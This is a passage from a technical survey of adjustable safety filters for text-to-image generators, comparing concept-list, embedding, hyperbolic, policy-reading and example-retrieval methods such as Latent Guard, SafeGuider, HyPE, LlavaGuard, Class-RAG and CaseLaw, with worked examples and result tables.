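The remaining term, **m**_I · **u**, depends on the concept but not on the picture, so each concept has its own baseline. As a hypothetical example, suppose the constant term is 0.15, and one picture matches "nude" as well as another matches "gore", which adds 0.04 to each score. If the baseline adds 0.02 for "nude" and subtracts 0.02 for "gore", the scores are 0.21 and 0.17. A shared threshold of 0.19 would then block the first picture and pass the second. Stable Diffusion's developers set a separate threshold for each of their 17 concepts.

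Latent Guard applies a single threshold to every concept on its list, but its training loss does not guarantee that one threshold will suit them all. The loss compares a concept's similarity to its own unsafe prompt with the same concept's similarity to other prompts. Adding a constant to all of that concept's similarities would leave the loss unchanged, so training rewards ranking prompts correctly for each concept but does not directly align the scales of different concepts.

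The scales seem to have ended up fairly close anyway, since Latent Guard's high AUC on prompts that named the concepts outright would be hard to reach if the baselines differed widely. But all of those concepts were harmful, and a list that also contains artists and politicians is a harder case. Steering has the same difficulty with edit strength, which Nguyen and Patel had to tune separately for nudity, artistic style and objects.

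### Removing one concept and sparing the rest

SAFREE removes the part of a word's embedding that lies in the space spanned by the listed keywords. How much harmless meaning this removes depends partly on the length of the list. In a 768-dimensional space, 17 keywords span at most 17 dimensions, and a random vector would lose about 2% of its squared length. With 400 independent keywords, it would lose about 52%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real embeddings are not random and similar keywords overlap, but a projection based on several hundred keywords can't be very selective.

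Listed concepts can also interfere with one another. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied only the list of concepts. They counted an image as harmful if either of two automatic detectors flagged it.

| Categories on the list | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.2% | 52.8% |
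| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering almost eliminated harmful images from sexual prompts when the list contained only sexual content, but nearly half the images were harmful when it contained all seven categories. An operator who adds categories as a precaution may therefore weaken the existing protection. For sexual prompts, steering away from hate alone gave slightly worse results than no steering. The interference varies by prompt type, however, since every list in the table helped with violent prompts, even the lists that did not include violence.

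Safe Latent Diffusion combines the whole list into one prompt, which gives a single direction. If the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from another category is (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4), and the push away from sexual content falls to a fifth of its strength.

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, CASG, computes a separate direction for each category at every denoising step and steers away from only the one closest to the direction in which the user's prompt is moving the image. When applied to SAFREE, it picks the category whose keywords account for most of the prompt's embedding and projects out only those keywords.

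| Prompt set | Safe Latent Diffusion | With CASG | SAFREE | With CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 25.2% | 9.8% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| *Unsafe Diffusion* | 15.7% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 17.5% |
| CoProV2 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

These percentages are again shares of harmful images. SAFREE improved less, so conflicts between categories probably cause only a small part of its failures. Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the category once, from the prompt. This did nearly as well as CASG on T2VSafetyBench (12.3%) but worse than ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion on *Unsafe Diffusion* (20.1%). They think GPT-4o misjudged mixed prompts and that a fixed choice cannot adapt as the image develops.

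CASG needs no training, but the operator has to sort the list into categories. When used with Safe Latent Diffusion, it also needs a separate prediction for each category at every step, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion alone needs one for the entire list.

### Word order, negation and context

A filter applies each entry in its concept list separately, so it cannot permit "child" and "beer" individually but block the combination. The operator can add "a child drinking beer" as an entry, but this only works if the encoder distinguishes a child with a beer from a child beside an adult with a beer.

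Koishigarina and colleagues tested this kind of distinction with simple scenes of two objects. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on three collections was 56%, 51% and 50%, compared with 50% for guessing. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises similar findings on Winoground, a test that pairs two images with two captions made of the same words in different orders. Models like CLIP score slightly above chance on it.

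The embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, though. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read one object's colour or other attribute from a single embedding. On new combinations, these classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time for text and 95% to 99% for images. Some of that accuracy doesn't require the information, since an encoder they had deliberately trained to ignore it still allowed 85% accuracy for text and 66% for images. But CLIP's results were well above that control. The information gets lost when the filter compares a text with an image.

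This matters most for filters that check images. Stable Diffusion's filter compares images with texts, so it would probably confuse a picture of a child drinking beer with one of an adult drinking beer beside a child. A trained prompt filter can learn the difference, because the text embedding contains it. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the comparison between texts and images by training a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, which would take little compute to add to an existing filter.

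Negation is harder. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and four captions to choose from. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when the correct caption stated what was absent, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP did so badly because it gives higher scores to captions that mention visible things. For a picture with a dog and no cat, it tends to score "This image does not include a dog" above "This image does not include a cat".

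One reason is that captions rarely mention what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% for such captions in the training data. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from increasing CLIP's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters, or from using the newer encoders SigLIP and AIMV2.

It is less clear whether better use of the same embeddings could fix this. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions. Using the activity of a middle layer of CLIP's text encoder, a linear classifier could tell the negated captions from the originals with at least 99% accuracy. Shifting the encoder's activity along the direction the classifier found raised the share of correct first results in an image search from 44.9% to 54.3%.

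By contrast, *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that a single embedding cannot represent negation, no matter how much data is used for fine-tuning. The intuition is that pictures without a dog can show almost anything else, so no single point is close to all of them. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can detect that a caption contains a negation without determining what it negates.

It is better for operators to avoid negations in a concept list, because a CLIP-based filter is likely to treat "violence without blood" much the same as "violence with blood". The same applies to the acceptable phrase in Espresso, where "peaceful" is a far better counterpart to "violence" than "no violence".

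Users also write negations, and a filter that ignores them will block "a battlefield with no blood". Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the generator follows negations. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared images from prompts that asked for a concept with images from prompts that excluded it. The score is the difference in how strongly the concept appears, so a generator that ignores negation gets 0. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored at most 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. The highest realistic score is well below 1, because even concepts that a prompt asked for appeared with an average strength of only about 0.64. Even so, the scores are low enough that writing "no blood" in a prompt does not reliably keep blood out of the image.

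Elfatairy and colleagues found the same problem in nine of the eleven image models they tested, which did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for positive statements to 31.3% for negated ones. A model that ignored the word "red" should draw a non-red cup most of the time, so the word must be making a red cup more likely even when it is negated.

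These results do not settle whether newer text encoders are better for filters. The eleven models include Z-Image-Turbo, whose encoder is a general language model, but when a picture is wrong, either the encoder or the image network could have lost the negation. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained specially on negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so the encoder is probably not the only obstacle. InGuard's accurate prompt grades show that a trained network can extract a lot of useful information from the newer encoders, but not that plain similarity works any better with them.

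Using a vision-language model instead of CLIP avoids part of the problem, but the wording of the question still matters. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight such models about the same images with and without a negation, for example "is the bench wooden?" and "is the bench non-wooden?". All eight agreed less with human annotators, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a 100-point scale, when the question contained the negation. An operator who steers with a question should therefore ask whether the unwanted content is present.

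Context can also make a sensitive word harmless. The harmless prompts in *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) include one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and one about a medical training simulation with gunshot wounds. A filter based on the nearest concept may well flag both.

### New names and other languages

An encoder returns an embedding for any string, whether or not it has learned what the string refers to. If an operator adds the name of a politician who became famous after the encoder's training, nothing warns them that the embedding may be meaningless.

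A filter on prompts may still catch the name itself, because the same letters in the list and the prompt produce similar embeddings. It would then work much like a word blacklist, so a description such as "the newly elected president" would probably get through. A filter on images cannot match names this way, because it needs a learned link between the name and a face. If the generator uses the same encoder, it may also be unable to draw the person from the name. The risk is greater when an old filter is used with a new generator, such as Stable Diffusion's original filter on a model with more recent training data.

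Liu and colleagues did not test new names, and evidence on other languages is also limited. InGuard's list has entries in both English and Chinese, which is a sensible precaution for an operator who does not know how well the encoder connects the two languages.

### SafeGuider: classifying the end of the prompt

SafeGuider classifies the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, a marker that the text encoder adds after the last word of the prompt, instead of using a list. Qi and colleagues measured how much each token in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder draws on the others through attention, and found that the end-of-sequence token did so most in every prompt of two collections. This is not very surprising, since CLIP's training uses that token to represent the whole caption, but it makes the token a natural place to look for meaning that depends on several words.

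They then compared harmless image captions, harmful prompts in ordinary language, and prompts that attack software had filled with odd strings. On a measure of the difference between two groups of embeddings, where 0 means identical, the harmless captions scored 0.496 against the harmful ordinary prompts and 0.993 against the prompts with odd strings. However, each group came from a different dataset, and the harmful group included prompts in the style of online art communities, with phrases like "digital illustration". Some of the measured difference therefore likely comes from style.

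SafeGuider's recogniser is a small three-layer network. Qi and colleagues built a collection of 19,860 labelled embeddings, 9,275 of them harmless, and trained the recogniser on about 80% of it. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, including pornography, violence and self-harm. If the recogniser classifies a prompt as unsafe, a search procedure tries removing different words until the embedding scores as safe but still resembles the original.

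The recogniser missed 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 1.40% of the others, although it had not trained on I2P. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of COCO captions. These error rates are low, but they may partly reflect the difference in style between I2P prompts and COCO captions. I2P also comes from users of image generators. Most of the images in Liu, Zhang and Long's test of I2P were safe, so a filter that flags nearly all of its prompts must also flag many that would have produced acceptable images. Harmless prompts written in the same artistic style would test false alarms better than COCO captions do.

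The rewriting step removed 82% to 93% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from six sets of sexual prompts. It added an average of about 12 seconds to a 65-second generation time.

Unlike a concept list, SafeGuider needs no words to locate a concept and no common scale for hundreds of scores, and it can in principle learn combinations. However, it must learn the policy in advance from labelled prompts. An operator can change the safety threshold, but adding a category means collecting examples and training again. A new encoder can also require training. For FLUX.1, which has two encoders, Qi and colleagues reused the recogniser on CLIP's embeddings but had to retrain it for T5's.

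### HyPE and HyPS: distance in hyperbolic space

HyPE, the detector from Maljkovic and colleagues, changes the geometry of the embedding space from flat to hyperbolic. In hyperbolic space, a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, rather than in proportion to it as on a flat surface. With the standard curvature, the circumference at radius r is 2π sinh(r).

| Radius | Circumference, flat | Circumference, hyperbolic |
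|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 466 |
| 10 | 62.8 | about 69,200 |

This extra room suits tree-like data, because the number of branches in a tree also multiplies at every level. General ideas can sit near the centre and more specific ones further out, with enough space to keep the branches apart.

HyPE uses the Lorentz model, which represents hyperbolic space as a bowl-shaped surface. With the standard curvature, a point on this surface satisfies

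−x₀² + x₁² + … + xₙ² = −1, with x₀ > 0

The centre is the lowest point of the bowl, (1, 0, …, 0). The distance from there to any other point, measured along the surface, is arccosh(x₀). HyPE flags a prompt as harmful if this distance exceeds a learned radius R. If R were 1.5, a prompt with x₀ = 1.25 would be at distance 0.69 and pass, while one with x₀ = 5 would be at 2.29 and be flagged.

The distance depends only on x₀, so the rest of the embedding does not affect the decision. HyPE therefore cannot identify which kind of harm it detected, and an operator cannot turn off filtering for just one kind. Changing R makes the filter stricter or more lenient for all kinds of harm at once.

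Maljkovic and colleagues trained HyPE only on harmless prompts, by choosing the R that minimises

½R² + (1 / nν) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

where n is the number of prompts, dᵢ is the distance of prompt i, and ν is a setting. The first part favours a small radius and the second penalises harmless prompts outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of training prompts left outside is about νR. They set ν to 0.0325, so a radius of 1 would leave about 3% outside. (Their text describes the effect of ν the wrong way round.)

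R is the only thing HyPE learns from harmless prompts alone. Its embeddings come from HySAC, an encoder already trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and texts. That training pushes harmful prompts away from the centre, so HyPE depends on labelled examples of harm almost as much as SafeGuider does.

It is hard to tell how much the hyperbolic geometry contributes. In HySAC's space, 91% of a prompt's five nearest neighbours had the same label (safe or unsafe) as the prompt, compared with 78% in CLIP's, but HySAC differs from CLIP in both geometry and safety training. Maljkovic and colleagues also tried a similar detector on CLIP's ordinary embeddings and reported a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66. Those numbers cannot all be right, because that precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.15.

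HyPE's near-perfect results on ViSU carried over to some other collections but not all. It caught 99% of the prompts in NSFW56K, a large set that describes explicit images, but only 66% of those in a subset of I2P. On SneakyPrompt, a set of paired harmful and harmless prompts, it caught 93% of the harmful ones with a precision of 68%, which implies that it also flagged about 44% of the harmless ones. Recall on ViSU's harmful prompts fell to 67% when attack software altered them.

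HyPS looks for the words that led HyPE to flag a prompt. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves the word embeddings in small steps from a neutral starting point to their actual values and adds up how much each word changes HyPE's output along the way. HyPS can then delete the most influential words or replace them with antonyms from a thesaurus. A third version uses a language model to suggest a substitute when the thesaurus has no suitable antonym.

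Deleting words made HyPE accept 85% of the prompts it had flagged. The version with the language model made it accept 65%, but preserved more of the original meaning. Maljkovic and colleagues also ran 3,702 unsafe captions through HyPS and used the output to search a collection of safe and unsafe pictures. With every version, about half of the top results were still unsafe.

Most of the words that HyPS picks out are explicit, but some, such as "legs" and "woman", matter only because of the words around them. Maljkovic and colleagues give the example of "a bird eating a head", in which no single word is harmful. To handle such cases, they tell the language model to read the whole sentence and change a word only if it makes the prompt harmful in context, for instance by replacing "head" with "bread".

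## Policies written as text or kept as labelled examples

A concept list cannot express a rule such as "nudity only in medical teaching", but an operator can write the rule out and give it to a vision-language model along with each image. The operator can also keep a library of past decisions for use by the filter, with anatomy drawings labelled as permitted and pin-ups as blocked. Both the text and the library can be edited while the service runs.

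### How a model applies a written rule

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a simple filter of this kind, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its input is the image, the text of one policy, an instruction to follow the policy's exact wording, and a question about whether the image violates the policy. The default policy on sexual content forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts". The operator of a nursing course could replace that policy with "The image shall not show exposed breasts or genitals, except in material for teaching medicine."

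The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and ShieldGemma 2 turns the probabilities of these two into a score:

score = (exp(L_yes / T) + α) / (exp(L_yes / T) + exp(L_no / T) + 2α)

L_yes and L_no are the logarithms of the two probabilities, and T and α are settings. When T is 1, the exponentials equal the probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "No" has 0.2 and α is 0, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Setting α to 0.1 gives 0.7/1.0 = 0.70, so α pulls the score towards one half. The operator compares the score with a threshold, so they can change both the rule and how readily the filter enforces it.

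Each request covers one policy, so a service with seven policies needs seven checks per image. The ShieldGemma team recommends caching the computation that all the checks share, including the processing of the image.

### What the operator can change

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole policy into one prompt. The policy has nine categories, including nudity, animal cruelty, and weapons or substance abuse. Each category has a list of what an image should not contain and a list of what it can contain. To permit anatomy drawings, an operator moves the relevant item from the "should not" list to the "can" list. To drop a category, the operator replaces its restrictions with a statement that the category is "non-violating". LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the best-fitting category, and a written rationale.

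Helff and colleagues collected 5,466 labelled samples and used 4,571 of them for training. To train LlavaGuard to adapt to policy changes, they took some images labelled unsafe, exempted the violated category in the policy, and changed the label to safe. In other samples, they exempted up to three categories unrelated to the violation and kept the label. Without these other samples, the model could have learned to answer "safe" whenever the policy contained an exemption. Both changes switch whole categories on or off, so LlavaGuard had less training on the finer edit that the nursing course needs.

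Helff and colleagues describe LlavaGuard's categories as extendable, but Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, list it as a system that allows no new ones. An operator can type a tenth category into the prompt, but the model's training gives little reason to expect it to apply that category well.

The same caution applies to ShieldGemma 2. It accepts any policy text, but its developers fine-tuned it only for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. The training data included about 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 images from the web. Gemini 2 Flash, a larger Google model, labelled them. If each policy kept its default wording throughout training, as the paper suggests, the training did little to teach the model how to respond to a change in wording.

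*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed to accept new categories. The operator writes a definition, and a language model called the policy parser rewrites it in a standard format. The operator also supplies a few text-only examples, so there is no need to collect harmful pictures. The 8-billion-parameter version performed best with four examples, and its performance fell when there were too many.

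Xu and colleagues argue that training on a single question per image makes a model worse at understanding pictures and following policies, so they wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each image. They also cleaned the data after each round of training. GPT-4o examined the model's mistakes and extended the policy if the mistakes involved content that the policy did not define. SafeVision and three other vision-language models then voted on whether each image fitted its category, and the researchers discarded images with low scores. This removes mislabelled images, but it may also remove the borderline images that are most useful for training a filter.

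In a test on eight categories outside the training data, SafeVision's 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard. Some of the eight overlapped with trained categories, such as guns and cocaine, which fit under weapons and substance abuse. Gambling and cults were further from the trained categories. The 2-billion-parameter version did poorly because it tended to use its trained categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

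*VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) involves no safety training. It uses off-the-shelf vision-language models and a prompt with two blanks, one for the type of image and one for the rule. For protest photographs, the rule forbids violence or violent acts intended to shock or disgust viewers. For school scenes, it forbids any aggressive behaviour, including minor physical altercations.

The system checks an image in stages:

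1. It extracts any text in the image and checks that.
2. It checks the whole image.
3. It enlarges individual regions and checks each one, with the full picture alongside for context.
4. If nothing has violated the rule so far, it describes the objects, then what they are doing, then any symbolism, and checks each description.
5. A language model makes a final check of the descriptions and the extracted text together.

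A violation found at any stage blocks the image. This helps catch small details, but false alarms add up. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 2% of permitted images, together they would flag about 18%. Exceptions can also fail, because a check based only on the extracted text may not identify a medical drawing, and later stages cannot unblock the image.

VModA is also slow. Off-the-shelf models often refuse to answer questions about harmful pictures, so Bao and colleagues generate ten answers to a question and have a language model combine them. An image with five enlarged regions needs 60 answers for the whole-image and region checks alone. Permitted images take the longest because they go through every stage.

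VModA flagged 73% to 95% of 300 frames from videos of school bullying, depending on the vision-language model, while three commercial filters with fixed categories flagged 6% to 41%. A rule written for the setting evidently helps, but every frame counted as a violation, so the test could not measure false alarms.

| Filter | Dropping a category | Rewording a rule | Adding a category |
|---|---|---|---|
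| LlavaGuard | Declare it non-violating, which training covered | Move items between the "should not" and "can" lists | Possible to write, but outside its training |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Stop running that check | Edit the policy text | Write a new policy, outside the three it was tuned for |
| SafeVision | Remove its definition | Edit the definition | Write a definition and about four text examples |
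| VModA | Remove the rule | Edit the rule | Write a rule |

VModA involves no safety training, so it fits the first meaning of "without retraining" introduced earlier. The other three filters fit the third meaning because they use a model trained to read policies.

### Training a model to obey the policy it receives

A model fine-tuned under a fixed policy can learn which pictures are unsafe without using the policy's text, so changing the text may not change its answers. Piao and colleagues showed an extreme case on their test set, SafeEditBench, where a model fine-tuned under a policy that permits everything kept answering "safe" under all four stricter policies.

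SafeGuard-VL learns to describe unsafe content before it learns to judge it. The first stage uses about 100,000 images from the internet. An ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes a caption for each image, usually leaving out the explicit details. A more permissive model then adds those details, changing as few words as possible. SafeGuard-VL trains on the images and revised captions, which don't include safe or unsafe labels.

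The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a policy and generates its own answers. Training strengthens the answers that earn a reward, which depends on whether the model's verdict matches the correct label. Piao and colleagues expected this to preserve more of the model's general abilities than training it to copy fixed answers.

In one example, the policy allowed guns in museum exhibits that teach about war. QwenGuard, a model from the LlavaGuard family, rejected a photograph of an antique revolver in a museum-like display, while SafeGuard-VL accepted it. QwenGuard also answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report. But SafeGuard-VL's second training stage reuses LlavaGuard's training set, so the policies it was trained on still differ mainly in which categories they exempt.

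In a variant of the method, Piao and colleagues added training images in which an editing model had replaced only the offending part, such as a weapon with a camera. The policy stays the same for the original and its edited copy. For PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues instead pair the same picture with different policies.

This required correct labels for each image under many policies. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows exposed genitals or has a medical context, and the majority answer was used for each fact. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts. Short programs then apply each policy to the recorded facts. In effect, the medical policy's program blocks an image if it shows nudity and has no medical or educational context, while the family-safe program blocks any image that shows nudity. An image can be labelled under another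 policy without being examined again, but any error in the recorded facts carries over into the labels.

PolicyShiftGuard receives a bundle of seven policies, one for each risk category, and has to flag an image that violates any of them. In the first stage of training, Song and colleagues shuffled the order of the policies and their identifiers so the model could not rely on a policy's position or name.

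The second stage uses pairs of prompts with the same image, where one bundle blocks the image and the other permits it. If s_block and s_permit are the model's scores for "this violates the policy" under the two bundles, the pair loss is

L_pair = max(0, m − (s_block − s_permit))

where m is the required margin. Suppose m is 1. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both bundles, say 2.0, and gets a loss of 1. If the scores are 2.3 and 0.9, the difference exceeds the margin and the loss is 0. Recognising nudity does not reduce this loss, because both prompts show the same nudity. Other terms in the loss train the model to give the correct answer to each prompt separately.

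Song and colleagues tested what the pair loss contributes on PolicyShiftBench, their collection of images under changing policies. The table gives the average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model size | After the first stage | Second stage without the pair loss | Second stage with the pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 65.8 | 56.1 | 66.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.9 | 59.2 | 76.9 |

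The extra training hurt performance without the pair loss. When the loss was included, the second stage improved on the first by only 0.9 points for the smaller model and 4.0 points for the larger one. The larger model's gain came entirely from policies with unfamiliar definitions, where its F1 rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

The model outputs only "false", or "true" and the violated category. Versions trained to write out their reasoning first were slower and scored lower, by 12.3 points for the larger model after the second stage. An operator who wants a written rationale may therefore have to accept less accurate decisions. The training policies were mostly short, structured and in English, so a long legal document or a policy in another language could be harder for the model to follow.

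### Class-RAG: correcting a filter by adding examples

Some boundaries are easier to show than to describe. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt filter developed at Meta that keeps one library of safe prompts and another of unsafe ones. Each entry has a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation. The filter embeds an incoming prompt and finds the two nearest entries in each library. It passes the new prompt and all four entries to a version of the language model Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for this task. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "unsafe".

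To correct a mistake, the operator adds the prompt to the library with the right label. Chen and colleagues estimate that the change takes effect in minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining a model. Products can share one model and each have their own library. Class-RAG fits the second meaning of "without retraining", and its one-off training took under 3.5 hours of GPU time.

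The first library came from CoPro, the collection built for Latent Guard, and includes some of its odd labels. An entry describing a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel is labelled unsafe, while a similar entry about a surgeon's confident hand is labelled safe. A medical service would have to find and relabel entries like the first.

These labels also cast doubt on Class-RAG's perfect score on CoPro's test prompts. No sensible policy would treat the two surgeons differently, so the model has probably learned patterns in the dataset, such as the positive tone of its safe prompts. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned without a library also got a perfect score.

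Chen and colleagues then tested Class-RAG on prompts from outside CoPro. They added up to 1,691 examples from *Unsafe Diffusion* and I2P++ to the library and tested on other prompts from the same two collections. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect filter and, for random guessing, equals the share of prompts that violate the policy.

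| Examples added to the CoPro library | AUPRC, I2P++ | AUPRC, *Unsafe Diffusion* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The first 212 examples account for more than half of the improvement on both collections. Without them, the filter was close to useless on I2P++. If I2P++ contains all 4,703 I2P prompts, about 16% of its prompts count as unsafe, so guessing would score about 0.16.

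The I2P++ result probably overstates how well a few examples can teach a policy. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in style, as in SafeGuider's test, and the new entries could have helped the filter recognise those styles. The test also shows only that examples help with other prompts from the same source.

Unsuitable examples can be worse than none. When Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples, it scored 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on *Unsafe Diffusion*, better than with four examples from the CoPro library. An operator entering a new market may therefore do better with no library than with one built for different traffic. With the full library, increasing the number of retrieved examples from four to eight raised the average I2P++ score, which also covers deliberately garbled prompts, from 0.677 to 0.721. However, more examples make the input longer, so each check takes more computation.

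To test whether the model follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the CoPro library and removed the explanations. The filter then rejected 99.49% of the safe prompts it had previously accepted, but only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts changed to safe. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which makes the model less likely to accept harmful content even when the examples label it safe.

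Adding unsafe examples seems to tighten the filter much more reliably than adding safe ones loosens it, which matters for an operator who wants to permit something. The test was extreme because the reversed library labelled plainly violent prompts as safe. Getting the model to permit an anatomy drawing is easier, but the experiment does not show how much easier.

Class-RAG checks only text. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) extends the idea to models that also take images. It builds a database of precedents by having a model criticise and revise its own predictions. The guardrail can then retrieve similar precedents at inference or be fine-tuned on them.

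### CaseLaw: letting the examples vote

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the final decision. The researchers, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, designed the system for posts that can contain text, images, video and audio.

A trained model called NoteCap first turns each post into a structured description. The description contains a topic, a subtopic, a type of expression such as "complaint", a summary of the main claim, and usually six to eight quotes from the post. A general-purpose encoder embeds the description, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from its library.

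Each case casts one vote for its label if its cosine similarity to the new post reaches that case's own threshold. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the winner is the one with the higher average similarity among the cases that voted for it. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator.

Suppose a service that forbids all nudity receives a request for an anatomical drawing of a woman's chest for a nursing course. The system retrieves four cases, all invented here:

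| Case in the library | Similarity | Threshold | Can vote? | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical drawing of a bare torso for medical students | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes | Block | Permit |
| Nude figure on a nursing revision card | 0.86 | 0.82 | Yes | Block | Permit |
| Breast examination with the patient in a gown | 0.84 | 0.75 | Yes | Permit | Permit |
| Pin-up of a topless model in a nurse's cap | 0.78 | 0.85 | No | Block | Block |

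Under the old labels, the vote is two to one for blocking. The service then decides to permit nudity in medical teaching, and its moderators relabel the first two cases. The same request now passes by three votes to none. The similarities and thresholds have not changed. The pin-up keeps its label, so it can still count towards blocking requests that resemble it more closely.

In a real library, the moderators have to find every case that a policy change affects. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and with example posts, then reviewing the results by hand. This can be a lot of work. In their own test of a policy change, a fifth of the labels changed, which would be about 8,000 in a library of 40,000 cases. Some thresholds may also need to change. Lu and colleagues set each one by testing how it affects recall and false alarms on posts labelled under the current policy.

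### How much the structured description adds

Lu and colleagues tested the structured description against two simpler inputs to the same encoder, the original text and an ordinary summary by a language model. These are the results on CoPro:

| What the system embeds | Precision, safe | Precision, unsafe | Recall, safe | Recall, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 61.0% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
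| Summary | 68.2% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| NoteCap's description | 85.4% | 90.5% | 88.4% | 87.9% |

The system missed about a third of the unsafe prompts when it used the original text. A modern encoder and a library of examples are therefore not enough on their own, which fits the earlier finding that words unrelated to a concept distort similarity scores.

Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to removing irrelevant detail. That makes sense for a long post, but CoPro's short prompts contain little to remove. On these prompts, NoteCap probably helps by adding an interpretation, such as a topic the prompt only implies.

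NoteCap was trained to do this on 100,000 posts that people or models had annotated with the same fields. CaseLaw's title calls the framework "training-free", but only later policy changes need no training, so CaseLaw belongs with Latent Guard and Class-RAG among the methods that need training once. NoteCap chooses its quotations by how relevant they seem to possible risks. Although it was not trained on the final labels of any one policy, it may still overlook details that no earlier policy covered, such as a newly protected cartoon character.

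An operator without 100,000 annotated posts could use a general model to write the descriptions. On the company's own posts, GPT-6.1-sol had a recall of 92.8% for violating posts and 86.2% for safe ones, compared with 94.9% and 89.0% for NoteCap. However, its descriptions varied between runs. Over five runs, the five nearest cases changed for 7.6% of the violating posts and 11.6% of the safe ones, while NoteCap's never changed. With GPT-6.1-sol, the same post could therefore occasionally get a different decision.

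The library also has to be large, balanced and varied. On the company's posts, the average F1 across four levels of risk rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the F1 fell to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A library in which three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates had a similar F1, 69.5%. A policy change that turns thousands of blocked cases into permitted ones can upset this balance, so the operator may need to collect new examples of what the service still blocks.

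## Setting thresholds and policies in a deployed service

CaseLaw sets a threshold for each stored case by testing it on labelled posts. A filter with a concept list needs the same kind of test for each concept.

### Choosing a threshold from examples

Suppose a children's service adds "gore" to a filter that compares finished images with text embeddings. The filter can score images for gore immediately, but the operator doesn't yet know which scores indicate it. To find out, the operator needs labelled images, especially ones near the boundary, such as open wounds that count as gore and Halloween face paint or spilled tomato sauce that doesn't. Two people should label each image separately. If they often disagree, the operator probably needs to fix the written rule before adjusting the threshold.

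These images are harder to judge than most of what users request, so the false positive rate measured on them will be higher than in ordinary traffic. To estimate the ordinary rate, the operator also needs a random sample of real requests. The operator can then try a series of thresholds and plot recall against the false positive rate. This table uses invented numbers to show three points on such a curve.

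| Similarity threshold | Recall, 200 violating images | False positive rate, 200 borderline images | False positive rate, 2,000 ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| 0.19 | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| 0.21 | 71% | 9% | 0.2% |

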